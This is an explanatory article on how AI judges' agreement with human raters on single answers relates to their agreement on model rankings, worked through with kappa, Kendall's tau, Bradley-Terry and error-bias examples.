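# Instance-Level and System-Level Agreement Between AI Judges and People

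## What does it mean for a judge to agree with people on single answers and on whole models?

An AI judge is a large language model (LLM) that scores or compares answers from other models. Judges came into wide use because chat assistants receive open-ended requests that have no answer key, and human comparisons of the answers are slow and expensive. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) named the practice "LLM-as-a-judge" in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They compared the judgments of OpenAI's GPT-4 with those of 58 expert raters, mostly graduate students, and of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where a user puts one request to two anonymous models and votes for the better answer. The human reference for a judge is a set of such votes or ratings, or a ranking that researchers build from them.

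A prompt is a request given to the system being tested. A system is a model, either alone or with its settings and surrounding software. A verdict is the judge's decision on one item, and it comes in one of two formats. In single-answer grading, the judge sees one answer and gives it a score, such as a number from 0 to 100 or one of five ratings from "very bad" to "very good". Reward models, which developers train to give answers a numerical score, also do single-answer grading. In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two answers to the same prompt and picks one or declares a tie.

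A single score can miss a small difference between two good answers, as Zheng and colleagues point out. With pairwise comparisons, the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of systems (20 systems form 190 pairs), so some leaderboards compare every system with one fixed opponent. Comparisons also suffer from position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears. When Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4 two similar answers from the same model and then swapped their order, its verdict stayed the same in only 65% of cases. They suggest asking the judge twice, once in each order, and counting a win only if the same answer wins both times.

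The most visible use of AI judges' verdicts is to compare systems. In *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?*, Hossain, Salvador and Karmaker (2026) asked 20 open models to fill gaps in stories and articles and had GPT-4.1-mini score the results on five qualities. They concluded that a model with 2 billion parameters, which scored 4.02 out of 5, outperformed one with 70 billion, which scored 3.71. To check the judge, two annotators rated 300 of the completions, and the judge's scores correlated with theirs at about 0.60 and 0.56 on average. This common kind of check measures agreement on single completions, so it doesn't directly test the conclusion about which model is better.

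Some applications use a judge's verdicts without adding them up. In best-of-n selection, a system writes n answers to one prompt and gives the user the one with the highest score. In screening, a judge passes or blocks one answer at a time. In training, the scores become rewards. One method, GRPO, samples a group of answers to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the rest of the group. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) used groups of eight in its experiments.

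### From verdicts to a ranking

A leaderboard starts as a grid of scores, with one row per prompt and one column per system. An aggregation rule then reduces each column to one number. *JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024), the first large-scale study of how well AI judges rank whole systems, used 500 prompts and 63 systems, so each judge produced 31,500 scores.

The simplest way to score a whole system is to average its scores on single answers. Another is the win rate, the share of comparisons that a system wins against the other systems or against a fixed opponent. Scores convert easily into wins, since the system with the higher score on a prompt wins that comparison. The two methods can still rank systems differently. A system that narrowly beats its rival on nine prompts and fails badly on the tenth has a win rate of 90% but may well have the lower mean. The win rate also depends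 on how ties are counted. A system with 40 wins, 40 ties and 20 losses has a win rate of 60% if each tie counts as half a win, and 67% if ties are excluded.

The third rule, the Bradley–Terry model, suits data in which some pairs of systems have met often and others never. It gives each system i a strength θᵢ and assumes that

P(i beats j) = exp(θᵢ) / (exp(θᵢ) + exp(θⱼ)).

A fitting procedure then finds the strengths under which the observed wins and losses are most probable. A gap of 0.85 between two strengths gives the stronger model a 70% chance of winning. Chatbot Arena has ranked models this way from its users' votes, and researchers can apply the same procedure to a judge's verdicts. Gera and colleagues note that when there are no ties, the procedure orders systems much as the win rate does.

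People's votes and the judge's verdicts each produce a ranking of the same systems. System-level agreement is how closely those two rankings, or the scores behind them, match. Instance-level agreement is how closely the judge's individual verdicts match the human reference, before any averaging.

### Ten prompts with the same total

The simplest instance-level measure is accuracy, the number of matching verdicts divided by the number of all verdicts. It flatters a judge when one outcome is common, because two parties who both choose A most of the time will often coincide by luck. Cohen's κ subtracts that luck:

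κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Here pₒ is the accuracy, and pₑ is the agreement expected if the judge and the people each kept their overall shares of A and B verdicts but assigned them to prompts at random. κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. When A and B verdicts are equally common, pₑ is 0.5, so an accuracy of 80% gives a κ of 0.6.

Now suppose that systems A and B each answer ten prompts, and that people and a judge choose as follows.

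| | Prompts 1–4 | Prompts 5–7 | Prompts 8–10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People prefer | A | A | B | A wins 7 of 10 |
| The judge prefers | A | B | A | A wins 7 of 10 |
| Same choice? | yes | no | no | 4 of 10 match |

At the system level, the agreement is perfect. The judge and people both give A a win rate of 70%, so both rank A first with a Bradley–Terry gap of 0.85. At the instance level, the judge's accuracy is only 0.4, lower than the 0.5 expected from a coin flip. Chance agreement is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, so κ is (0.4 − 0.58) / 0.42, or about −0.43. No judge that gives A seven wins could do worse, because it must match people on at least four of these prompts.

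The judge makes two kinds of error: wins wrongly given to A and wins wrongly given to B. Its accuracy depends on their sum, here 3 + 3, while the error in A's win rate depends on their difference, here 3 − 3 = 0. A judge can therefore also agree with people on most prompts and still rank the systems wrongly. Suppose another judge prefers A on prompts 1 to 4 and B on the rest. It matches people on seven of the ten prompts, with a respectable κ of 0.44, but all three of its errors go against A. A's win rate falls to 40%, so this judge wrongly ranks B first, even though it is more accurate than the first judge.

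Real data include ties, and a κ or accuracy figure means little unless the reader knows how the study treated them. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 matched their expert raters on 66% of first-round comparisons with ties included, and on 85% when both sides named a winner (guessing would give 33% and 50%). Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five judges re-judge 4,000 Chatbot Arena contests. They kept only human votes with a winner but allowed the judges to declare ties, so every tie from a judge counts as a miss. Suppose the human votes are evenly split, and a judge calls 15% of contests tied and matches the human vote on 70% of the rest. Its κ would be about 0.30 under this rule, compared with 0.40 without the ties.

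### Measures for rankings and scores

For two rankings the usual measure is Kendall's τ. Take every pair of systems, let C be the number of pairs that judge and people order alike, and let D be the number they order differently. Without ties,

τ = (C − D) / (C + D).

τ is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The median τ among the five judges of Han and Kim was 0.67. Nine systems form 36 pairs, so a judge with that τ puts 30 pairs in the human order and reverses 6. On the single votes behind the same rankings, the median κ was 0.22. Subtracting 0.22 from 0.67 isn't meaningful, because the two measures count different things. They also use different human references. κ compares each verdict with one vote from one user, who may have had unusual taste or clicked carelessly, whereas τ uses a human ranking that pools thousands of votes.

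Researchers also use τ on single answers, where ties are common. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) shows how ties can distort the results, using six answers that people score 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One metric scores them 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, and gets only one of the 15 pairs wrong. Another scores them 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and so gives different scores to the answers in six pairs that people scored as ties. The common variant τ_b is almost the same for both metrics, at 0.78 and 0.77. Deutsch and colleagues propose using the share of pairs a metric gets right, counting correctly predicted ties, which is 0.93 for the first metric and 0.60 for the second.

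Where both sides give scores, a correlation coefficient takes the size of the differences into account. Pearson's r for paired scores x and z is

r = Σ(x − x̄)(z − z̄) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(z − z̄)²),

where x̄ and z̄ are the averages. The formula leaves open which scores to pair, and here published figures most often confuse their readers. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*, set out the choices on the grid. Let xᵢⱼ be the judge's score for the answer of system i to prompt j, and zᵢⱼ the human score, with n systems and m prompts.

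- Within-prompt correlation takes one prompt at a time, correlates the n judge scores with the n human scores, and averages the results over prompts: (1/m) Σⱼ r(x₁ⱼ, …, xₙⱼ ; z₁ⱼ, …, zₙⱼ).
- Correlation of system means averages each system's scores first and correlates the n averages: r(x̄₁, …, x̄ₙ ; z̄₁, …, z̄ₙ), where x̄ᵢ = (1/m) Σⱼ xᵢⱼ and z̄ᵢ is the same average of human scores.
- Pooled correlation ignores the grid and computes one r over all n × m pairs of scores.

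Within-prompt correlation describes how well a judge orders rival answers to the same request, which is what best-of-n selection needs. Correlation of system means describes how well the judge orders whole systems, which is what a leaderboard needs. Pooled correlation describes neither, because it also rises when the judge gives higher scores on prompts that every system answers better. The difference can be large. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) reports a pooled correlation of 0.47 for a judge whose within-prompt correlation was 0.27.

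Pooling still has advantages. Gao and colleagues compared 12 correlation measures on 32 automatic metrics and six collections of human ratings. Pooled Pearson correlation was the best at telling two metrics apart and gave the most stable order of metrics when they split the data in half. Among the ways of grouping scores, correlation of system means was the weakest on both counts, as one would expect with only 5 to 16 systems. But the stability of pooled correlation doesn't help anyone choose a judge if it measures the wrong quantity.

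If a judge gives every answer to a prompt the same score, the formula for within-prompt correlation divides by zero. Researchers usually leave such prompts out of the average, which can inflate it. When Deutsch and colleagues rounded one metric's scores into a few coarse steps, its within-prompt τ rose by a wide margin because the scores on hard prompts became ties and those prompts were dropped. Similar terms can also refer to different measures. Deutsch and colleagues use "group-by-item" for the within-prompt measure, while Gao and colleagues use "item level" for the correlation of a single system's scores across prompts.

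Some studies measure agreement at both levels on the same answers. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), people and a panel of AI judges rated 300 answers from 25 models for behavioural traits. For guardedness, the correlation between human and judge ratings was 0.60 across single answers and 0.78 across the models' average ratings. For deference, it was 0.14 across single answers and remained poor after averaging.

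### The same split in machine translation

Translation researchers faced this problem long before language models were used as judges. Their standard metric since 2002 had been BLEU, which scores a translation by the word sequences it shares with a human reference translation. The yearly Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a contest that compares such metrics with human ratings, over whole systems and over single sentences. Wei (2019), in *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation*, reported that in these contests, for translation into English, BLEU's correlation with human ratings was above 0.9 over systems but below 0.5 over sentences.

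Wei's analysis of Chinese–English data from 2017 suggests how a metric can misjudge single translations but still rank systems fairly well. BLEU scored a faithful paraphrase about the closing of two factories at 0.07 because it shared few words with the reference. It gave 0.71 to a two-word translation that left a person's name in Chinese characters. Overall, its scores for bad and average translations overlapped heavily. But translations that nearly copied the reference were almost always good, and BLEU identified those. In Wei's reading, that was enough to rank the systems roughly correctly.

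Agreement on single sentences is weak partly because human ratings of them also disagree. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had professional translators rate the same translations in two ways. One group gave a mark from 0 to 6, and another labelled every error. The two methods mostly agreed on the ranking of systems, but their τ over single segments (roughly, sentences) was only about 0.5. Automatic metrics did much worse on segments. For English to German, their average τ with the error labels was 0.23 over segments, compared with 0.64 over systems.

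WMT still evaluates metrics at both levels, though the measures keep changing. For sentences, the organisers have mostly used within-prompt τ, though they used a pooled version in 2021 and several groupings in 2022. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) objects that τ penalises reversing two nearly equal translations as heavily as reversing a good one and a bad one. The boundary between the levels is also disputed. The official system-level measure of 2024 and 2025 uses sentence scores to calculate the confidence in each comparison of two systems, and *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) argues that a measure's meaning and intended use should determine its level.

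That seems right, and Wei had already made much the same distinction. Researchers who choose between systems need a metric that agrees with people about systems, while anyone who wants to train on a metric needs it to agree with people about sentences. He also warned the first group that BLEU agreed poorly with human judgments of rule-based translation systems, and that its correlations had improved partly because later comparisons left such systems out.

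The ten prompts illustrate both concerns. The judge's six errors do not distort the leaderboard, because three favour each system, but it is hard to know when errors will balance like this and the totals can be trusted. If the same judge chose which answer each of ten users received, six would get the one they like less, compared with only three if everyone received the answer from A.

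## How can many wrong verdicts add up to the right ranking?

In the ten-prompt example, the judge's six errors did not change A's win rate because three favoured A and three favoured B. The ranking can be right even if the errors don't balance exactly. Let w be the share of prompts on which people prefer A. If w is above 1/2, the judge still ranks A first as long as its errors lower A's win rate by less than w − 1/2 overall.

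Random errors usually meet this condition. Suppose the judge gets each comparison wrong with the same probability e, whichever system deserves the win. A keeps a share 1 − e of its own wins and picks up a share e of its rival's, so on average the judge measures its win rate as

(1 − e)w + e(1 − w) = (1 − 2e)w + e.

The measured win rate is a straight line in w, and it slopes upwards whenever e is below one half. A system with a higher true win rate therefore has a higher measured one, so the ranking stays the same for any number of systems. The measured rate minus one half equals (1 − 2e)(w − 1/2), so the errors shrink every system's distance from one half by the same factor. At e = 1/2 all systems have the same measured rate, and above that the order reverses.

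If e = 0.3 and w = 0.6, A should win 60 of 100 comparisons, but the judge gives 18 of those wins to B and 12 of B's wins to A, which leaves A with 54. The judge's accuracy is 70%. Chance agreement is 0.6 × 0.54 + 0.4 × 0.46 = 0.508, so κ is only about 0.39. With enough prompts, this judge will still rank A first almost every time. But the Bradley–Terry gap between the systems falls from 0.41 to 0.16, so they look closer on the leaderboard than they should.

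A judge that marks single answers right or wrong may have different error rates for right and wrong answers. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, write q₁ for the share of right answers that the judge accepts and q₀ for the share of wrong answers that it rejects. A system with true accuracy θ then has an average measured accuracy of (q₀ + q₁ − 1)θ + (1 − q₀). With q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7, a system that is right 50% of the time appears to be right 60% of the time, and one that is right 90% of the time appears to be right 84% of the time. The judge overstates the weaker system's accuracy and understates the stronger one's, but their order holds because the same two error rates apply to both systems. When q₀ and q₁ both equal 1 − e, the formula reduces to the one for win rates.

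### What random errors cost

Random errors balance only on average. In any real sample they leave some imbalance, and a lead that they have shrunk from ten points to four is harder to tell apart from luck. The standard error of a measured win rate m from n verdicts is √(m(1 − m)/n). For m to lie 1.96 standard errors from one half, the usual threshold for statistical significance, the sample must have

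n = 1.96² · m(1 − m) / (m − 1/2)².

With error-free labels, m is 0.60 and n is about 92. With the judge from the example, m is 0.54 and n is about 600. At those sample sizes, the worse system still comes out ahead about once in 40 tries. With only 100 of the judge's verdicts, the worse system would come out ahead about 18% of the time, compared with less than 2% for 100 error-free labels.

The judge needs more verdicts almost entirely because the lead shrinks. The term m(1 − m) stays close to one quarter, while (m − 1/2)² is multiplied by (1 − 2e)², so the judge needs roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many verdicts. The table applies both formulas to two systems with a true win rate of 0.6.

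| Error rate e | Accuracy | κ | Measured win rate | Verdicts needed | 1/(1 − 2e)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.00 | 0.60 | 92 | 1 |
| 0.10 | 90% | 0.79 | 0.58 | 146 | 1.6 |
| 0.20 | 80% | 0.59 | 0.56 | 263 | 2.8 |
| 0.30 | 70% | 0.39 | 0.54 | 596 | 6.3 |
| 0.40 | 60% | 0.19 | 0.52 | 2,397 | 25 |
| 0.45 | 55% | 0.10 | 0.51 | 9,600 | 100 |

For most of this range, the extra verdicts are affordable. Han and Kim paid about $157 for the judging in their study, which included 50,000 verdicts, so each one cost well under a cent. A judge with 70% accuracy that needs six times as many verdicts as a person is still far cheaper. As accuracy approaches 50%, the cost climbs steeply, and there may not be enough suitable prompts even if the budget allows for more verdicts.

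Researchers who know e can undo the shrinkage by solving the equation for w, which gives (0.54 − 0.3)/(1 − 0.6) = 0.6, the true win rate. Lee and colleagues solve the general form of the equation, after estimating q₀ and q₁ from a smaller set of answers that people have also labelled. The correction restores the distances between systems but adds no information about which system is better. Dividing by 1 − 2e enlarges random fluctuations as much as the lead, so the variance of the corrected win rate grows by the same factor of 1/(1 − 2e)², and uncertainty about e increases it further.

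Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, points out that this instability can be severe in practice. The paper uses J for q₀ + q₁ − 1, which is 1 − 2e when the two error rates are equal. In its case study, two AI judges marked answers to exam questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. The highest J was 0.67, on mathematics, which multiplies the number of verdicts needed by about 2.2. The lowest was 0.09, on biology, which would multiply it by more than 100. The confidence interval for the biology J includes zero, and if the true value is zero, no number of verdicts would help.

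### More prompts or more verdicts per prompt?

A researcher with money for 600 verdicts could judge 600 prompts once each, or judge 200 prompts three times each and take the majority verdict for each prompt. The first plan usually gives a better ranking.

Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, compare two classifiers, programs that sort items into two classes, on a test set whose labels are each correct with probability q. Random label errors multiply the expected difference in measured accuracy by 2q − 1, which is 1 − 2e again. Dorner and Hardt prove that, for a large enough fixed labeling budget, one label on each of many items is more likely to identify the better classifier than a majority vote on fewer items. Their numerical search over more than four billion settings suggests that the result also holds for small budgets.

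If three verdicts on the same prompt had independent errors, their majority would be wrong 21.6% of the time instead of 30%. This would lower the number of prompts needed from about 600 to 294, but each prompt would take three verdicts, so the total number of verdicts would rise to about 880. Dorner and Hardt acknowledge that repeated labels can still be worthwhile when new items are expensive, when the aim is to measure a classifier's exact accuracy, or when label errors favour the worse classifier. The first exception may well apply to AI judges, since every new prompt also requires a new answer from each system.

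The calculation overstates the benefit of repetition, however, because a judge's errors are not independent across repeated verdicts. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two older OpenAI models compare the same pairs of answers to 29 tasks 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's majority verdict for that task. On roughly three in ten tasks no verdicts differed, while on a similar share more than one in five did. Yagubyan deliberately chose hard cases, in which both answers were good. In Han and Kim's study, where answers came from ordinary use, three repeats gave the same result on 81% to 100% of contests, depending on the judge.

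Yagubyan recommends majority votes and finds that it takes 11 verdicts, on average, to recover the 50-verdict majority with 95% probability. But a majority vote only recovers the judge's settled verdict, which may still be wrong. Suppose a judge with a 30% error rate departs from its settled verdict 13.6% of the time, whether or not that verdict is right. Its settled verdicts are then wrong on about 22.5% of prompts, and repetition can't lower that figure. Even if 11 repeats recovered the settled verdict perfectly, a researcher would need about 314 prompts and 3,500 verdicts to match 600 single verdicts on different prompts.

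*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for language models in the German public sector, scored the same answers ten times with one judge and once with each of three judges. The spread between judges was two to four times the spread between repeated runs, depending on which quality was scored. Much of the disagreement between judges therefore comes from stable differences in how they score, which rerunning a judge does not remove.

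There is also a reason to prefer more prompts that has nothing to do with the judge. A may be better at cooking questions and B at tax questions, so the result depends on which prompts the researcher happens to pick. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates this data noise from the noise of sampling repeatedly on one question. Applied to a judge that gives r verdicts on each of n prompts, the variance of the average is

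σ²(prompts)/n + σ²(runs)/(nr).

Raising r reduces only the second term, whereas raising n reduces both. Giving all systems the same prompts also helps. If a prompt is hard for every system, or makes the judge strict with every system, that effect cancels out when the systems' scores are compared.

### Errors on close and distant pairs

AI judges and people are both less reliable when two answers are close in quality, but so far we have assumed that every comparison is equally likely to be wrong. Brocai and Becker (2026) argue in *Pair Difficulty Matters* that errors on close pairs matter little and that the usual measures of judge quality count them too heavily.

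The argument starts from the Bradley–Terry model. If the stronger item leads by a gap Δ in strength, its probability of winning is exp(Δ) times its probability of losing, so the logarithms of the two probabilities differ by Δ. The fitting procedure chooses the strengths that maximise the log-probability of the verdicts. Flipping a verdict against the stronger item lowers that log-probability by Δ. At a gap of 0.1, the stronger item should win 52.5% of the time, and a flipped verdict lowers the log-probability by 0.1. At a gap of 3, the stronger item should win 95% of the time, and a flipped verdict lowers the log-probability by 3, which is 30 times as much.

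Each flipped verdict moves one win from one item to the other, so the damage to a ranking depends on which items the flips favor. Suppose a judge flips 30 out of 100 verdicts, whatever the gap in strength between the two items. At a gap of 0.1, about 16 of the flips take a win from the stronger item and 14 give it one, so it loses one or two wins overall. At a gap of 3, about 29 take a win away and only one gives a win back, so it loses about 27. Errors mostly cancel out when the items are close in strength, but as the gap grows, more of them favor the weaker item. These errors pull the items' estimated strengths together, so the same number of comparisons yields a less accurate ranking.

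Brocai and Becker first tested the idea in a simulation. They drew strengths from a normal distribution, generated human choices from the Bradley–Terry model, and built judges that each matched exactly 60% of those choices. The judges differed only in whether their disagreements were spread evenly over all pairs or concentrated, to varying degrees, on pairs far apart in strength. The correlation between a judge's ranking and the true ranking fell sharply as its disagreements moved to these distant pairs. The effect was larger when the strengths were uniformly distributed, which creates more distant pairs. It was smaller for judges that guessed on close pairs instead of actively disagreeing, and it faded as overall agreement rose, because then every judge ranked well.

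For real data, Brocai and Becker used 200 school texts that teachers had compared for ease of understanding and 200 student essays with human marks. Six small models from OpenAI, Google and Mistral compared pairs of texts in both orders. Brocai and Becker then asked whether more consistent judges, meaning those that pick the same text in both orders more often, also rank the texts more accurately.

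| Pairs used to measure consistency | Correlation with ranking accuracy |
|---|---|
| Quarter with the largest gaps in human rating | 0.897 |
| Quarter with the smallest gaps | 0.245 |
| All pairs | 0.559 |

Only the first correlation was statistically significant. Results for Gemma-3-4B, one of the Google models, show how misleading the overall figure can be. On the school texts, it chose the same text after the swap in only 22% of pairs, and whenever its choice changed, it had picked the text shown first both times. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano chose the same text in 78% of pairs. Yet the two models' rankings had correlations of 0.68 and 0.69 with the teachers' ranking. Brocai and Becker treated Gemma's inconsistent choices as ties when they combined the two orders, and its consistent choices on distant pairs were enough to sort the texts.

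The evidence is thin, though. The correlations rest on only 12 points, one for each combination of six judges and two collections, so a correlation of 0.559 that misses significance may still reflect a real, moderate relationship. All the texts come from education, and the judges ranked individual texts, each with its own human rating, instead of systems that answer many prompts. The real-data test also concerns a judge's consistency with itself, so the claim about agreement with people depends on the algebra and the simulation. These show convincingly that two judges with equal accuracy can rank very differently, but they don't show where a given judge's errors fall. Brocai and Becker add that close pairs matter more on leaderboards of similarly strong models, which have few distant pairs.

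### When a biased metric beats a small human sample

People's ratings contain errors too. Researchers who can afford only a few human ratings may choose the wrong system more often than they would with a cheap metric, even one that judges single answers badly.

Suppose that system A is truly two points better than B on a scale of 100, and that individual human ratings have a standard deviation of 25. With 100 ratings per system, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so people rank B first 29% of the time. With 1,000 ratings each, this falls to about 4%. Suppose also that a metric understates A's lead by 0.8 points but is cheap enough to run on as many answers as researchers like. It measures a lead of 1.2 points and gets the order right every time. A metric that understates the lead by 2.5 points gets the order wrong every time. The human averages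 are unbiased, but their variance is high enough to reverse the order. The metric's average has almost no variance, so its bias reverses the order only when it exceeds the true difference.

Wei and Jia (2021), in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, measured this trade-off on WMT data from 2016 to 2019, which gave them 1,324 pairs to rank from 261 systems that translated into English. They resampled the ratings and translations many times to estimate how much of each method's error came from bias and how much from limited data. BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare a translation with a reference translation, chose the wrong system in 10.2% of pairs. Bias accounted for 8.6 of those percentage points, and that error would remain even with unlimited translations. The full human evaluation, with over a thousand judgments per system, was wrong in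 an estimated 4.7% of pairs. But human error rises as the sample shrinks. At about 600 judgments per system, people did no better than BERTScore, and with fewer judgments they did worse.

More careful raters would only partly close the gap. Wei and Jia also simulated a perfect annotator, who gives every translation exactly the average score people would give it. This annotator still needed about 300 judgments per system to match BERTScore, because a system translates some sentences better than others and a small sample may not reflect its overall quality. The perfect annotator would need at least 10,000 judgments to reliably detect a difference of one point out of 100. The five best Chinese–English systems of 2019 were within three points of each other.

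The advantage disappears when the bias is large. Wei and Jia repeated the analysis on 17 systems that summarise text, and even the best metrics ordered about 30% of pairs of systems wrongly. Almost all of that error came from bias, so more summaries would not have helped. The analysis also treats the average rating from the WMT raters, a mix of crowdworkers and researchers, as the truth. Professional translators notice different faults, so the same metrics could look better or worse when measured against their average rating.

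An AI judge can have the same statistical advantage over individual voters. Suppose 60% of users prefer A on every prompt, and the judge always chooses A. It matches a randomly chosen user's vote 60% of the time, and its κ is 0 because it never varies its verdict. It also greatly overstates A's lead. But it takes only a handful of the judge's verdicts to rank A first, compared with about a hundred user votes. The effect was milder in Han and Kim's study. Two of the five judges reached the human result on 22 of 23 pairs of systems with 25 verdicts per pair, while on eight of the 23 pairs it took 50 or more user votes. The other three judges failed to reach the human result on a quarter or more of the pairs.

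### The assumption about which system gains

These results all depend on the judge not favouring the worse system by more than the true difference between the two. In the derivation, e is the same whichever system deserves to win. In Brocai and Becker's simulation, the chance of an error depends on the size of the gap, not on which system wrote the text. Wei and Jia's metrics are biased, but the ranking stays correct only if the biases are too small to change the sign of the difference.

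Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) state in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a bias in scores leaves the ranking unchanged if it is the same for every system. If the biases differ, the ranking is still correct with enough data as long as each bias is smaller than half the smallest gap between two systems.

When two systems are close, a judge whose errors slightly favour one of them can reverse their ranking. In every 100 comparisons, the judge with 70% accuracy wrongly took 18 wins from A and wrongly gave it 12. If it took 21 and gave 9, its accuracy would still be 70%, but A would win only 48 comparisons and B would rank first. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) treats such favouritism as a separate component of a benchmark's error, specific to each combination of system and judge, and finds that adding prompts does not reduce it. With 60,000 verdicts instead of 600, the judge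 would still rank B first, and the confidence interval would be ten times narrower.

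## When do a judge's errors change the order of the models?

Suppose people prefer system A to system B in 55 of every 100 comparisons. One judge misses 25% of A's wins but only 5% of B's. Another judge gets 30% of comparisons wrong, whichever system people prefer.

| Per 100 comparisons | One-sided errors | Random errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wins the judge takes from A | 13.75 | 16.5 |
| Wins it wrongly gives to A | 2.25 | 13.5 |
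| A's measured wins | 43.5 | 52 |
| Agreement with people | 84% | 70% |
| κ | 0.68 | 0.40 |

The judge with one-sided errors agrees with people far more often, so anyone choosing between the two judges by accuracy or κ would pick it, but it wrongly ranks B first. Its errors reduce A's total by a net 11.5 wins, and A could lose only five without falling behind. The judge with random errors gives more of A's wins to B, but its errors in A's favor offset most of them, so A stays ahead.

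### How much bias an agreement rate allows

Dorner and colleagues turn this into a general result. It covers any evaluation in which each answer either succeeds or fails, whether success means answering a question correctly, beating a rival's answer or being safe. Let θ be a system's true success rate. As before, q₁ is the share of successes that the judge recognises (its true positive rate), and q₀ is the share of failures that it recognises (its true negative rate). The judge's bias for that system is the average measured score minus the true one:

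bias = (1 − q₀)(1 − θ) − (1 − q₁)θ.

The first product is the share of answers that fail but get credit, and the second is the share that succeed but get no credit. For A in the example, the bias is 0.05 × 0.45 − 0.25 × 0.55 = −0.115. B's wins are A's losses, so the two error rates swap for B and its bias is +0.115. A's true lead of 10 points becomes a measured deficit of 13 points.

A judge's errors can change the order of the systems when the rates q₀ and q₁ depend on which system wrote the answer. If each rate is the same for every system, the order doesn't change as long as the judge does better than chance. A bias of the same size for every system also preserves the order, because it shifts all scores equally.

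A judge can agree with people on most results and still put two systems in the wrong order. Agreement depends on the sum of the judge's two kinds of error, crediting failures and missing successes, while its bias is the first minus the second. If the judge agrees with people on a share r of a system's results, its bias can range from −(1 − r), when every error goes against the system, to 1 − r, when every error favours it. (The system must have enough successes for the judge to miss, or enough failures for it to credit.) The judge could therefore overstate one system's score by 1 − r and understate a better one's by the same amount. Even with unlimited prompts, an agreement rate of r on both systems guarantees the right order only if their true scores differ by more than 2(1 − r).

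A judge with 84% agreement is guaranteed to rank a system above its rival only if the system wins more than 66% of their comparisons, a lead of more than 32 points. At 95% agreement the lead must exceed ten points, and at 99% it must exceed two. Leading models often differ by only a few points, so Dorner and colleagues conclude that guaranteeing the correct order would require more than 99% agreement for every system on the list.

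These are worst cases, in which every error about one system favours it and every error about its rival counts against the rival. Even the one-sided judge in the example fell short of this, with a bias of 11.5 points out of a possible 16. Dorner and colleagues also tested the opposite extreme, purely random errors, on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. A simulated judge that gave the correct answer 60% of the time and otherwise picked a wrong one at random ranked the models almost perfectly.

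### When a weaker model grades stronger ones

Suppose researchers use one classifier as the judge, treating its answers as the answer key for other classifiers that sort items into the same two classes. The judge's errors completely reverse the order of the other classifiers if they are all strictly better than the judge, meaning that each is right on every item the judge gets right and on some others.

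Let the judge be right on 80 of 100 items. Every candidate matches it on those 80. On the other 20 the judge is wrong, and since there are only two classes, a candidate matches it there only by being wrong as well. A candidate with true accuracy θ therefore has a measured accuracy of

0.80 + (1 − θ).

A candidate that is right 85% of the time scores 95%, one that is right 95% of the time scores 85%, and a perfect one scores 80%. Better candidates score lower because every mistake they avoid is one they would have shared with the answer key.

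The effect is weaker with more than two classes, because two wrong answers need not match. One real system is also rarely better than another on every item, although Dorner and colleagues cite evidence that better classifiers come close to this. They illustrate the problem on MMLU, using answers from GPT-4, which gets 84% of the questions right, as the answer key. They compared Claude Sonnet with a series of artificially improved versions, made by correcting some of its wrong answers. GPT-4's key badly distorted their order. A correction raises the measured score if GPT-4 had the right answer, but lowers it if GPT-4 had made the same mistake as Claude.

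In a more realistic test, Llama-3-70B, with 79% accuracy, graded the top ten models on a public MMLU leaderboard from July 2024. Many models were out of place in the resulting ranking, though the order was not fully reversed. Accuracy alone doesn't explain these results, since the simulated judge with 60% accuracy did much better. Its errors were random, whereas GPT-4 and Llama share mistakes with other language models and give them credit for those mistakes.

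### Why three score levels are harder than two

Both kinds of reversal depend on error rates that differ between systems. Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Judging LLMs*, ask what researchers could learn if the rates never differed. In their idealised case, among answers that deserve the same score, the judge gives each possible score at the same rate for every system. Researchers have unlimited prompts but no human labels, so they don't know how often the judge is wrong.

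With two score levels, such as pass and fail, constant behaviour by the judge is enough to preserve the ranking. The share of a system's answers that the judge passes lies between 1 − q₀, for a system that always fails, and q₁, for one that always succeeds. Both limits are unknown, but if the judge does better than chance, it always passes a larger share of a better system's answers. Vossler and colleagues also allow a judge to treat its own answers differently from other models' answers. The ranking can still be recovered with at least two judges and four systems.

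With three or more score levels, constant behaviour no longer guarantees the right order. Suppose a judge scores 100 answers from each of two systems, A and B, on a scale from 1 to 3. It gives A a score of 1 on 10 answers, 2 on 80 and 3 on 10, and gives B a score of 1 on 25 answers, 2 on 40 and 3 on 35. The table shows two explanations that fit these scores exactly.

| What the judge does | A's true 1s, 2s, 3s | B's true 1s, 2s, 3s | A's true mean | B's true mean |
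|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores every answer correctly | 10, 80, 10 | 25, 40, 35 | 2.00 | 2.10 |
| Gives a 2 to half the answers that deserve a 1 | 20, 70, 10 | 50, 15, 35 | 1.90 | 1.85 |

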